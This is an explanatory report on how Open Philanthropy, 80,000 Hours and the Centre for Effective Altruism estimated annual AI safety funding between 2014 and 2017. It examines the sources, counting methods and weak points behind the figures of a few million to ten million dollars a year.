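# Early estimates of annual technical AI safety funding, 2014–2017

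## What were the early funding estimates, and who made them?

Technical AI safety is research in computer science and mathematics on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Between 2015 and 2017, writers in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good, estimated that this research and closely related work received between a few million and about ten million dollars a year worldwide. They cited the figure as evidence that the problem was neglected, meaning that it received few resources, so extra money or another researcher might achieve more there than elsewhere.

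The claim goes back to a handful of documents. In order of date:

- August 2015: Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a funder's first look at the cause. It contains no total for the field. The nearest thing to a headline figure is a budget of about $1 million a year for each of two institutes.
- April 2016: 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, a short post announcing a longer profile of the problem. Headline figure: "well under $10 million a year".
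- May 2016: Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Open Philanthropy should make the cause a priority. He called it "highly neglected", but there is no dollar total in his section on neglectedness.
- 1 February 2017: Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a tally of budgets organisation by organisation. Headline figure: $6.56 million for 2016, in a series that runs from $1.75 million for 2014 to a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.
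- 2017: a revised 80,000 Hours profile by Robert Wiblin. Headline figure: $9 million for 2017, which his summary table rounds up to $10 million.

Only the February 2017 tally is based on a published list of who was spending what. Sebastian Farquhar wrote it, and AI Impacts reposted his article on 20 February as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The range of "a few million to ten million" partly reflects growth, since the low figures describe 2014 and 2015 and the high ones are forecasts for 2017.

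### The publishers and their ties

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. It announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its old writeups are now on a website under that name.

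The 2015 writeup was what its staff called a shallow investigation, meaning they worked for a fixed time and used the result to decide whether to look further. A list of the main groups, with whatever budget figures were available, was enough for that decision, which may be why nobody added the figures up. The original copy, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), carries a note that staff had not researched or vetted it to their usual standard.

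80,000 Hours gives career advice, and its problem profiles help readers choose what to work on. Wiblin scored each problem on its scale, neglectedness and solvability. He gave AI safety 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on funding of $10 million a year.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the effective altruism community. Farquhar wrote his article to show that community how it was dividing its money and what it might be overlooking. He included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field had pointed out to him.

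The three publishers had close ties. 80,000 Hours was part of CEA in 2017, as Wiblin told his readers, and he had been CEA's research director and then its executive director. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017) introduced himself as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the cause. Farquhar thanked Dewey for help with the tally, and Wiblin spoke to him for the profile.

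They were also close to the organisations in the count. Karnofsky wrote that most of the groups working to reduce these risks had connections to effective altruism. The money ran along the same lines:

- In 2015 Open Philanthropy made a $1.2 million grant in this cause, which Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* records.
- It later gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the two institutes with a million-dollar budget, although Open Philanthropy staff wrote that they had strong reservations about MIRI's research.
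- CEA held one of the small grants that appear in its own tally. It also ran a fund that made grants to organisations working on catastrophic risks.

Luke Muehlhauser had moved from executive director of MIRI to research analyst at GiveWell by the time the 2015 writeup came out. Wiblin's interviewees included the executive director of MIRI and the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the other institute with a million-dollar budget. Wiblin named both institutes as places to donate.

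It is hard to see who else could have made the estimates, because in 2015 and 2016 much of the information, especially about companies, was available only through private conversation. Farquhar got his company figures by asking researchers how they spent their time. But this also means the documents do not corroborate one another as three independent counts would. A low estimate also helped the publishers' case, since Open Philanthropy's staff were arguing for attention to a new cause and 80,000 Hours was asking people to change careers.

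There is some evidence that they did not keep the total low on purpose. A more liberal definition of the field makes the total larger, and Andrew Critch, whom Farquhar thanked for help, complained that Farquhar's definition was much more liberal than his own. He made the complaint in an undated post, *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, which used the same data.

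### The field they were counting

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's tally, almost all AI safety work in 2014 took place at MIRI and FHI, which together spent $1.75 million.

MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its research relied more on mathematics and formal logic than on the machine learning most AI researchers were doing. FHI was a research centre at the University of Oxford, founded in 2005 according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2014 its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. FHI studied threats to humanity in general, and Farquhar described its AI work as mostly "macrostrategy" (very broad questions about humanity's long-term course), with a limited technical part. So when the field consisted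 of these two organisations, only about half of it was technical.

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) recalled that two and a half years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been complaining that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. Peter found the complaint "somewhat plausibly" true and credited *Superintelligence* with much of the change since. The complaint is consistent with the tally, although it leaves out FHI and Yudkowsky had an interest in making it.

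By 2016 Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with some explicit AI safety programme. Most were university teams with a single small grant. The later arrivals that matter most for the funding figures are these:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, dates from 2014. It matters here mainly as a channel for other people's money. In 2015 Elon Musk promised it $10 million to pass on to researchers.
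- DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, had a technical safety group of three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount split among several people.) Most of the group had only just joined.
- OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit AI research company with backing from Musk and others. Farquhar guessed that safety research there took up somewhere between half of one person's time and one and a half people's.
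- Google Brain, a deep learning project inside Google, got the same guess.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September of that year, reported that Open Philanthropy had put $5.5 million towards its launch.

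Open Philanthropy promised CHAI $5.5 million, nearly as much as Farquhar recorded for the entire field in 2016. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

### What a yearly total can mean

The totals differ partly in the kind of work they cover. Wiblin defined technical research as work in mathematics and AI to solve the "control problem", the problem of getting a highly capable machine to act as people intend. A typical project might look for ways a learning system could infer people's values from their behavior, so that nobody has to write them down by hand. AI strategy is research on how society should handle advanced AI, including policy and forecasting. Wiblin's examples include how to keep countries from racing each other to build powerful systems, and when AI might reach particular capabilities. Open Philanthropy made nearly the same distinction, between technical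 research to reduce the risk of accidents and strategic and policy work to prepare society.

Most of the headline totals include both kinds of work, and Farquhar's also includes outreach, ethics and rationality training. Critch split a yearly total of about $9 million from Farquhar's data and counted $5 million of it as technical. By that split, quoting the $9 million as technical AI safety funding overstates such funding by about $4 million.

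Totals also differ in when they count money. Those on a spending basis count it in the year the work is done, while those on an award basis count it in the year the funder announces the grant, even if the grant pays for several years. Pledges come earlier still, when a donor has promised money but nobody has granted or spent it. If one organisation receives a donation and regrants it to another, a careless counter may enter the money under both.

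Take an invented case. In December 2014 a donor promises $900,000 to a foundation for safety research. In October 2015 the foundation announces that all of it will go to a university team as a three-year grant. The team needs time to hire, so it spends $200,000 in 2016, $300,000 in 2017 and $400,000 in 2018. Four people who count this money in good faith could write down the following, in thousands of dollars:

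| Method | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Award basis | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Spending basis | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 900 |
| Foundation's award plus team's spending | 0 | 900 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,800 |

The first three rows have the same total, but no two of them match in any year before 2018, except where both show zero. Counting money when it is spent suggests that the field grew steadily from 2016, while counting it when it is awarded suggests one good year followed by a collapse. The last row counts the same $900,000 twice, an error that would be hard to spot in a long list of organisations because each entry looks correct by itself.

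The 2015 figure for Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also depends on whether money is counted when it is pledged, awarded or spent. Musk pledged $10 million in 2015. Later that year, FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* named 37 research teams that would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Farquhar tried to count money when the work was done, and he assumed that these teams spent nothing until 2016, so the programme added nothing to his 2015 figure. His total for the whole field that year, $3.28 million, is less than half of what FLI had awarded.

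In a 2015 update, Open Philanthropy described the cause as important and worth investing in, but remained unsure how to judge its "crowdedness" after Musk's commitment. He had promised $10 million, but almost none of it had been spent, so the field could look crowded or nearly empty depending on whether one counted money promised or money spent.

The choice matters even more for OpenAI, which by Wiblin's account had $1 billion in pledged donations, about a hundred times the largest headline figure on the list. In the same profile, Wiblin put the whole world's spending on AI safety at $9 million. The two figures are compatible only because the $1 billion had only been promised and because most of OpenAI's researchers worked on AI in general.

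FHI's Strategic AI Research Centre received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, so three organisations could each have reported the same funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism tally includes it only once, under FHI. Farquhar warned that, because regranting was common in the field, the tally may still have counted some money twice.

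## What did Open Philanthropy's writeups of 2015 and 2016 count?

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five institutes that worked on risks from AI and gave a money figure for two of them. Neither this writeup nor the longer case for the cause that Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, made in May 2016 gives a total for the field. Any total has to be assembled from partial figures, which are hard to combine.

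### The five institutes

Because the 2015 writeup was a shallow investigation, Open Philanthropy staff left some questions open and asked readers with more information to get in touch. Most of the page is about whether the risks were real and whether research could reduce them. Near the end, a paragraph on Elon Musk's donation and a table of institutes describe who else was working on the problem.

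They did know some of these institutes well. GiveWell staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011, and Karnofsky met its people in 2013 and again in 2014. But Open Philanthropy presented the table only as examples of "small non-profit/academic institutes". It leaves out companies, and it leaves out university researchers who worked on the problem outside a dedicated institute. These are its figures:

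| Organisation | Figure given | Year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,237,557 in revenue | 2014 |
| FHI | About $1 million annual budget | 2013 |
| Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Not available | – |
| FLI | Not available | – |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Stanford University | Not available | – |

Staff explained each of the three gaps with the words "new organization". Citing informal conversations, they added that CSER, FHI and FLI worked on threats to humanity in general, with a significant interest in AI.

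### Where the MIRI and FHI figures came from

Open Philanthropy staff took the first figure, $1,237,557, from MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) and quoted the relevant sentence in a footnote. The table lists this amount as revenue, but the quoted sentence gives it as donations only. MIRI also had about $97,000 in investment gains, interest and dividends that year, excluding its volatile cryptocurrency holdings, and about $12,000 from ebook sales and a giving programme. Adding these to the donations gives total revenue of about $1.35 million.

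Neither number is what MIRI spent, and donations can be a poor guide to how much research an organisation is doing. MIRI raised slightly more in 2013 than in 2014 because of a single gift of about $525,000 from a new donor. Yet it started 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. If Open Philanthropy had made its table a year earlier, it would have shown a larger figure for MIRI even though the research team was smaller.

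The money also paid for non-technical work. In 2014 MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports, and also published 15 strategic analyses, five papers or chapters on AI strategy and 54 interviews with experts. It co-sponsored a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. Eliezer Yudkowsky continued writing his Harry Potter fan fiction, which MIRI considered a surprisingly effective form of outreach. The review doesn't break down costs, so it doesn't show how much of the $1.2 million went to technical work.

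The FHI figure comes from Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, which records that the institute had an annual budget of about £700,000 "in the last year". Ó hÉigeartaigh managed much of FHI's day-to-day work. Open Philanthropy's staff quoted the sentence, inserted "2013" in brackets, and converted the sum to about $1 million. Elsewhere in his notes, Beckstead treated £600,000 as equal to $1 million. At that rate, £700,000 is about $1.17 million, so the table rounds it down.

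Beckstead was an FHI researcher at the time and warned readers that he might have gone easy on the institute in his questions. By August 2015 he was a research analyst at GiveWell, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a page explaining its contribution to FLI's research programme. These connections are probably not a serious problem for a plain budget figure, but they are another example of the close ties among the people doing the counting.

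The £700,000 budget covered more than AI safety. Beckstead used "FHI" for two closely related Oxford projects, the institute itself and a programme on the impacts of future technology. The budget directly paid for 12 staff, nine of them researchers. More than 80% of the money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, and most of the researchers worked under "fairly substantial constraints" from those funders. One of FHI's programmes was a collaboration with the insurer Amlin on systemic risk. FHI's staff had also advised governments on global health and written about human enhancement and the emulation of brains on computers. Beckstead named six people who had made progress on AI risks, some of whom also worked on other things, but he did not say what share of the budget went to AI. The $1 million is therefore an upper limit on what FHI spent on AI safety in 2013,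 and the actual amount was probably much lower.

The same notes contain some figures for CSER, whose row Open Philanthropy's staff left blank. By April 2014 CSER had received £60,000 in seed funding from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, and had spent some of it. It had another £24,000, and a commitment of £50,000 a year that it expected to last three years. Counting the seed funding, the £24,000 and one year of the commitment in a single year would give £134,000, or roughly $220,000 (calculated at Beckstead's exchange rate). CSER had not yet started its research programmes. Including it would have made little difference to a total, at least on the 2014 figures.

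### Adding up the table

Adding the two known figures, MIRI's donations for 2014 and FHI's budget for 2013, gives about $2.2 million. This is too low as a total for the field because it leaves out MIRI's other income and other organisations, and because FHI's budget was rounded down. It is too high as a total for technical AI safety because it includes strategy, outreach and unrelated research. The later CEA tally, which counted spending, has $1.75 million for the same two institutes in 2014.

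Musk's $10 million appears just above the table. Adding it to the institutes' budgets gives more than $12 million, which is far too high as an annual figure because the $10 million was a single donation. According to Open Philanthropy's page about its FLI grant, FLI planned to give out about $6 million of the $10 million in the first round, and Musk's money had to be spread evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. If that is also spread evenly over three years, the two contributions work out to about $2.4 million a year.

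The first round would have roughly doubled the $2.2 million, but the two amounts overlap because one of the winning projects was at MIRI and another was a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Not all of the first round was for technical research, either. In January, CSER (2015) said that a majority of the donation would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

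Open Philanthropy's staff named only Musk under the heading "Funders", though elsewhere in the writeup they described Tallinn as a major MIRI donor. They did not mention their own contribution to FLI's programme, although Tegmark (2015) had already announced it on 1 July in *And the winners are…*.

### What the FLI applications showed

Open Philanthropy staff wrote that FLI had received over 300 grant applications requesting nearly $100 million. Their source was Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015), a short post of 30 March that reported "about 300" applications for about $100 million. By July he was giving the number as almost 300, so "over 300" is slightly too high.

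When Open Philanthropy's staff discussed whether anyone could make progress on the problem yet, they cited the applications for $100 million as a sign that researchers would take the work on. The applications are fairly good evidence of that, because hundreds of teams applied at short notice to a programme on an unusual topic. The staff did not conclude that the field could have absorbed forty or fifty times as much money as it had, even though the request was far larger than the million dollars that each of two institutes had.

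The $100 million in requests is much weaker as a measure of room for funding. Applicants could ask for up to three years of support, so it was not a yearly amount. FLI had invited proposals on law, ethics, economics and education as well as computer science. These were also first-round requests, and Tegmark and his colleagues invited only about the strongest quarter of applicants to submit a full proposal.

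Open Philanthropy's additional funding is a better guide. Its staff and a technical adviser read the applications, decided that $6 million would leave good projects without money, and attended the panel meeting where the final choices were made. According to Open Philanthropy, another $1,186,000 was enough to pay for every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Those proposals therefore cost about $7.2 million over three years, which works out to roughly 7% of what applicants had requested. Staff thought the proposals were strong overall, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect.

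That 7% may understate what good researchers could have used. FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which pushed budgets down. Some proposals from leading institutions, which Open Philanthropy considered strong, dropped out between the rounds, and staff suspected that the small grants on offer were part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes that many of the projects had an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than staff would expect one graduate student to cost.

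The same update gives reason to discount the demand further. Staff had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. Of the 37 funded projects, Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, thought four particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and put low confidence in these judgements. Still, they suggest that much of the $100 million was for work that a funder concerned with AI safety would not have wanted to fund.

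### The case for neglectedness in 2016

In a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He claimed that the work under way was "well short of what it productively could be". A dollar total would measure only the work under way, so checking his claim would also require an estimate of how much more useful work could be done.

Karnofsky relied on judgement for the size of the gap. AI and machine learning were a large and growing field with plenty of academic and corporate money, but most of it was not aimed at reducing risks. A few organisations concentrated on the risks, but few of their staff had experience in mainstream AI research. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take up the technical problems, but saw little in their field's culture or institutions that would reward them for it. He also wanted more institutions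 with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI.

Karnofsky's survey of funders also gave no figures. Musk had turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors were either giving less or focusing on other aspects of the problem.

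He said these statements drew on "substantial work" by staff to build a thorough picture of the researchers, funders and key institutions. Staff planned to publish a landscape document that would be largely consistent with the previous year's, which was presumably the August 2015 writeup. If so, the published figures behind the 2016 claim of neglect were still MIRI's donations for 2014 and FHI's budget for 2013.

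Staff had also asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers to talk and had spoken to 25 of them. Most had not spent significant time thinking about the risks of advanced AI. This is decent evidence that mainstream researchers were paying the subject little attention, although a few prominent people whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were about Open Philanthropy's plans and views, and Karnofsky reported nothing from them about budgets.

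Karnofsky listed neglectedness among his reservations. He called the case for it fairly strong but said it left "plenty of room for doubt", because several well-funded AI labs and many researchers had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might end up covering everything Open Philanthropy had in mind. He also saw few grants that were ready to make. He thought some existing organisations could use substantially more money, but he expected most of the good opportunities to take a lot of staff time to develop, and staff time was scarcer at Open Philanthropy than money. So even if the total for 2015 or 2016 was small, a willing donor could not necessarily have made it much larger quickly.

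### Dewey's overview in 2017

In his 2017 talk, Dewey gave no total for spending and no count of researchers. He said that neglectedness "still looks really high" and that he had not seen many other funders enter the field. He mentioned big grants to Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal but did not give the amounts. He also did not quote from the CEA tally, although he had helped with it.

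He said that Open Philanthropy would like to start tracking how the fields of technical safety and AI strategy grew, which suggests that in 2017 the largest funder in the area did not yet have a regular count of its own. Open Philanthropy planned to make those fields larger and better. It could not run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but it could at least measure the fields' growth.

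## How did the Centre for Effective Altruism build its totals for 2014 to 2017?

In February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar estimated that the AI safety field had spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He worked mostly from websites, grant lists and annual reports, and filled gaps by talking to people in the field. He did not send organisations a questionnaire, so many of them had probably never confirmed the figure next to their name.

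Farquhar's spreadsheet has one row per programme, with budgets for the four years and, in most rows, a link or short note on the source of the figures, so readers can redo most of his sums. Most of the rows are for grants from FLI, which also funded the research project behind the tally and which Farquhar thanked for that funding.

### What he counted

Whether a project described itself as AI safety or someone in the field suggested it, Farquhar wanted organisations that were, in the words of the Centre for Effective Altruism article, "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence". He left out two kinds of work:

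- Research on verification, control, auditing or transparency by people who had other reasons for doing it. (Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.) Some of this might have been useful for safety, but he found its relevance hard to judge and its budgets hard to get.
- Policy work on near-term AI.

Whether a project counted could depend on who had paid for it. The tally includes $200,000 that FLI gave Carnegie Mellon University for faster verification of AI systems that control physical machinery. It would leave out a similar project funded by an ordinary government grant. Farquhar thought his data represented "moderately-well" the people who saw themselves as working on AI safety, which is a more modest claim than measuring all the research that might make AI safer.

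The exclusion of near-term policy may explain why three of FLI's 37 grants have no row. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists them: $116,974 for work on regulating autonomous agents, $136,918 for work on autonomous weapons, and $69,000 for a meeting on AI and the future of work. Including them would have added about $0.12 million to the 2016 total. But Farquhar kept a project on AI threats to the financial system and another on the transition to an AI economy, so he doesn't seem to have applied the exclusion strictly.

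He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet has only 45 rows and 33 different names, because several organisations appear more than once (Stanford has four rows, and MIRI and Carnegie Mellon have three each). He may have counted organisations for which he had no budget. CSER and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, both on Open Philanthropy's 2015 list of institutes, have no row.

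Small omissions of this kind probably have little effect on the total, because most of the money was in a few rows. In 2016, five rows made up two thirds of the total: MIRI's main budget, DeepMind, FHI's general budget, FHI's Strategic AI Research Centre and OpenAI.

### Turning budgets into yearly spending

To get from this list of programmes to yearly totals, Farquhar did roughly the following:

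1. He looked for a budget on a public page, such as MIRI's 2016 fundraiser or FLI's list of awards. If he couldn't find one, he asked someone or guessed.
2. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share from its mix of projects.
3. He tried to put the money in the year when the work took place.
4. For FLI's grants, he assumed that every team spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later.
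5. For companies, he estimated how much time researchers spent on safety and multiplied it by $300,000 per full-time equivalent. That rate was supposed to cover overheads and computing as well as salaries.
6. He went through regranted money by hand and tried to enter it only once.

Duke University's row is an example of the fourth step. FLI awarded Duke $200,000 for a project on building ethics into AI. Farquhar's schedule puts $74,000 of this in 2016 and $62,000 in 2017, which the spreadsheet rounds to $0.07 million and $0.06 million. The remaining $64,000 falls after 2017, so it isn't in any of his four totals.

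He applied the schedule consistently. Of the 34 FLI grants with a row, 33 match the schedule's 2016 figure to the nearest $10,000. The exception is the Strategic AI Research Centre, which won $1.5 million. Its row has $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.50 million in each of the next two years, as if the centre had started work in October 2015 and spent evenly. So the 2015 total includes a little of FLI's money, despite the rule that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year.

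OpenAI's row shows how the fifth step worked. Its entry for 2016 is $0.45 million, enough for one and a half people at $300,000 each. The note beside it reads "Maybe PC full, and 50% DA?" The initials presumably stand for Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who worked on safety there. If so, Farquhar thought Christiano might be spending all his time on safety and Amodei half of his.

Other notes also show how informal the estimates were. The note for DeepMind is "Estimated loosely based on LO and 3 new hires", where LO is presumably the DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau. The source listed for FHI's general budget is "Conversation", and the source for a small Yale group studying the global politics of AI is "Guess".

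The sixth step may have missed some double counting at MIRI. MIRI's main row has $1.75 million for 2016, the same amount Farquhar gave in the article as its budget. Two more rows contain its FLI grants, worth another $0.11 million that year. If the $1.75 million was everything MIRI planned to spend, it already included work those grants paid for.

### Adding up the rows

The table below groups the spreadsheet's rows by the kind of evidence behind them, with amounts in millions of dollars. The group figures and sums were calculated from a saved copy of the spreadsheet, which rounds every entry to the nearest $10,000.

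| Group | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, main budget | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 | MIRI's fundraiser page |
| FHI, general budget | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 | Conversation |
| FLI grants, except the one to CFAR | 0 | 0.13 | 2.25 | 2.00 | Published awards, with assumed timing |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 | Conversations and a standard cost per person |
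| New university centres | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.50 | Mostly university announcements |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | An FLI grant for 2016, a guess for 2017 |
| FLI's own activities and the Yale group | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | FLI's annual report and a guess |
| Sum of the rows | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 | |
| Farquhar's headline total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 | |

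The rows for 2014 and 2015 add up exactly to the totals. The 2016 rows add up to $0.02 million less than the total because of rounding. Applying Farquhar's 37% to the exact amounts in FLI's annual report, instead of using the rounded entries, gives a total of $6.56 million.

The rows for 2017 add up to about $0.43 million less than the headline figure of $10.5 million. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the exact grant amounts add up to slightly less still, $10.05 million. The headline figure could be a typing error that left out a zero, or Farquhar could have changed a row after writing the article. Neither the article nor the spreadsheet explains the gap.

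The article's table of spending by field gives a third figure for 2017, $9.09 million. In that table, Farquhar marked the line for rationality training, which is CFAR's, "tbd" (to be determined). Adding his $1 million guess for CFAR brings the total to about $10.1 million, which is close to the sum of the rows but still short of the headline figure of $10.5 million. For most purposes, "about $10 million" is a safer description of his forecast.

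The labels for ethics and outreach seem to be swapped in the same table. It lists $1.10 million for outreach in 2017, but the spreadsheet lists that amount under ethics and only $0.16 million under outreach. This doesn't change the total or the technical part, which was $4.66 million in 2016.

The text also disagrees with the spreadsheet on AI strategy budgets. Farquhar wrote that they grew by about 20% in 2016, but in the spreadsheet they rise by about 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. He correctly attributed most of the previous year's growth to MIRI and the first company researchers, which together account for $1.40 million of the $1.53 million increase.

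### When the FLI teams did their work

According to Farquhar, the field's spending doubled between 2015 and 2016. The accuracy of this claim depends on when FLI's grantees started spending, because their grants added about $1.8 million in 2016 and, apart from the Oxford centre's, nothing in 2015.

Farquhar said that his schedule came from aggregate data and that the figures were "lagged slightly" because money takes several months to get through university bureaucracies. His percentages appear to come from FLI's own spending. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the research grants. In 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), it spent $2.6 million, 84% of it on research projects. Those payments were about 37% and 31% of the $7 million that FLI had awarded, which match the percentages Farquhar used for 2016 and 2017.

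He seems to have taken the years in which FLI paid the teams and moved everything back by a year. The 2016 report came out after his article, so he presumably got the figures directly from FLI. He thanked Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI member, among others. The nearly equal shares also fit how the programme worked. Open Philanthropy staff explained that most projects lasted several years, but FLI had to issue the money as a series of one-year grants.

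Some delay is reasonable, since a university can receive a grant long before it hires anyone, but a full year is probably too long. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015. In April 2017 Open Philanthropy staff wrote that the projects had been running for a year and a half, which also puts the start in autumn 2015. Some teams produced papers in 2015. FLI credited two, on learning people's preferences from their imperfect decisions, to a grant held by Owain Evans at Oxford.

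The next table shows how much the totals change when the 33 FLI grants that follow Farquhar's schedule are timed differently and everything else stays as he had it. The totals are calculations, in millions of dollars.

| Assumption about the FLI grants | 2015 total | 2016 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's schedule | 3.28 | 6.56 | 100% |
| Even spending over three years from October 2015 | 3.68 | 6.38 | 73% |
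| Spending in the year that FLI paid the money | 5.08 | 6.27 | 23% |

The second row is probably closest to what happened, although not every grant lasted three years and new projects tend to spend slowly at first. The 2016 total hardly changes, so the estimate of the field's size that year is much more reliable than the estimate of its growth rate. Farquhar called the delay "a significant assumption" and warned that the schedule would be wrong for individual grants.

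He seems to have applied the same schedule to money that FLI had already spent on its own activities. In 2015 FLI spent about $87,000 on outreach, mainly its news site, and $145,000 on conferences, mainly a meeting in Puerto Rico that January. The spreadsheet includes none of this spending in 2015, and its entries are 37% of each sum in 2016 and 31% in 2017. Counting the money in the year FLI spent it would raise the 2015 total by about $0.23 million, or 7%.

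The rows for later years may also be too low. FLI spent about $340,000 on outreach and conferences in 2016, compared with the spreadsheet's $80,000, although some of the outreach was about nuclear weapons.

### The least certain entries

The number of company researchers is the weak point that involves the most money. The three companies account for $1.6 million in 2016, about a quarter of the total, and $2.1 million in the forecast. Farquhar called his estimates of company spending "very rough", and both the number of researchers and the cost per person are uncertain. If each researcher had cost $500,000 instead of $300,000, the companies would have spent $2.7 million in 2016, and the total for the field would have been about $7.6 million.

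The headcounts are just as uncertain. He guessed half to one and a half people for each of OpenAI and Google Brain, but in the spreadsheet he used 1.5 for OpenAI and 0.5 for Google Brain. Using 0.5 for both would lower the 2016 total by $0.3 million, and using 1.5 for both would raise it by the same amount. The spreadsheet also includes $0.15 million for OpenAI in 2015, enough to pay one person for six months, although OpenAI only launched that December.

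DeepMind's entry for 2016, $1 million, is probably too high. It would pay for a little over three people for the whole year, but the team only reached that size at the end of 2016. If the team averaged two people over the year, the entry should be $0.6 million. He counted FLI's grantees late to allow for hiring time, but seems to have counted DeepMind's new staff as if they had been there since January.

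Even with accurate headcounts, the company rows would be a poor guide to how much more research was getting done. Several important researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and similar places. In Farquhar's model, someone who leaves a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI costs roughly ten times as much, so total spending rises even if the person does the same work. He thought such moves might have raised spending much more than output, although he allowed that a researcher could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind.

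The next item in the forecast is $1.5 million for three new university centres: CHAI at Berkeley, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and a programme on the ethics of AI at Carnegie Mellon, which is marked "Few details" in the spreadsheet. Farquhar assigned each $0.5 million for 2017. The identical round numbers look like placeholders, and he said he had not interviewed the centres about how fast they could grow.

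CHAI's entry for 2016 is only $50,000, although Open Philanthropy pledged it $5.5 million. If the three centres hired more slowly than expected and spent half as much in 2017, the forecast would fall by $0.75 million.

The third weak point is the guess for CFAR, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. It involves less money than the other two, but it is the largest single guess in the spreadsheet. Its note reads "Guess for 2017 figure" and links to an Open Philanthropy grant. CFAR's plans for the year were not public, and Farquhar thought $1 million was probably too low.

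He also counted CFAR differently from one year to the next. By his own account, CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but he entered zero for that year. For 2016 he entered $0.04 million, which is only the first part of a $111,757 grant from FLI, and for 2017 he entered what looks like CFAR's whole budget. Much of CFAR's apparent growth therefore comes from the change in method. Counting its full budget throughout would raise the 2015 total to $4.20 million, and counting only the FLI grant would lower the 2017 forecast to about $9.1 million.

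CFAR and the new centres account for about two thirds of the increase in the rows between 2016 and 2017. FHI's general budget adds another $0.6 million, a figure also based on a conversation. Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" and invited readers to send him corrections.

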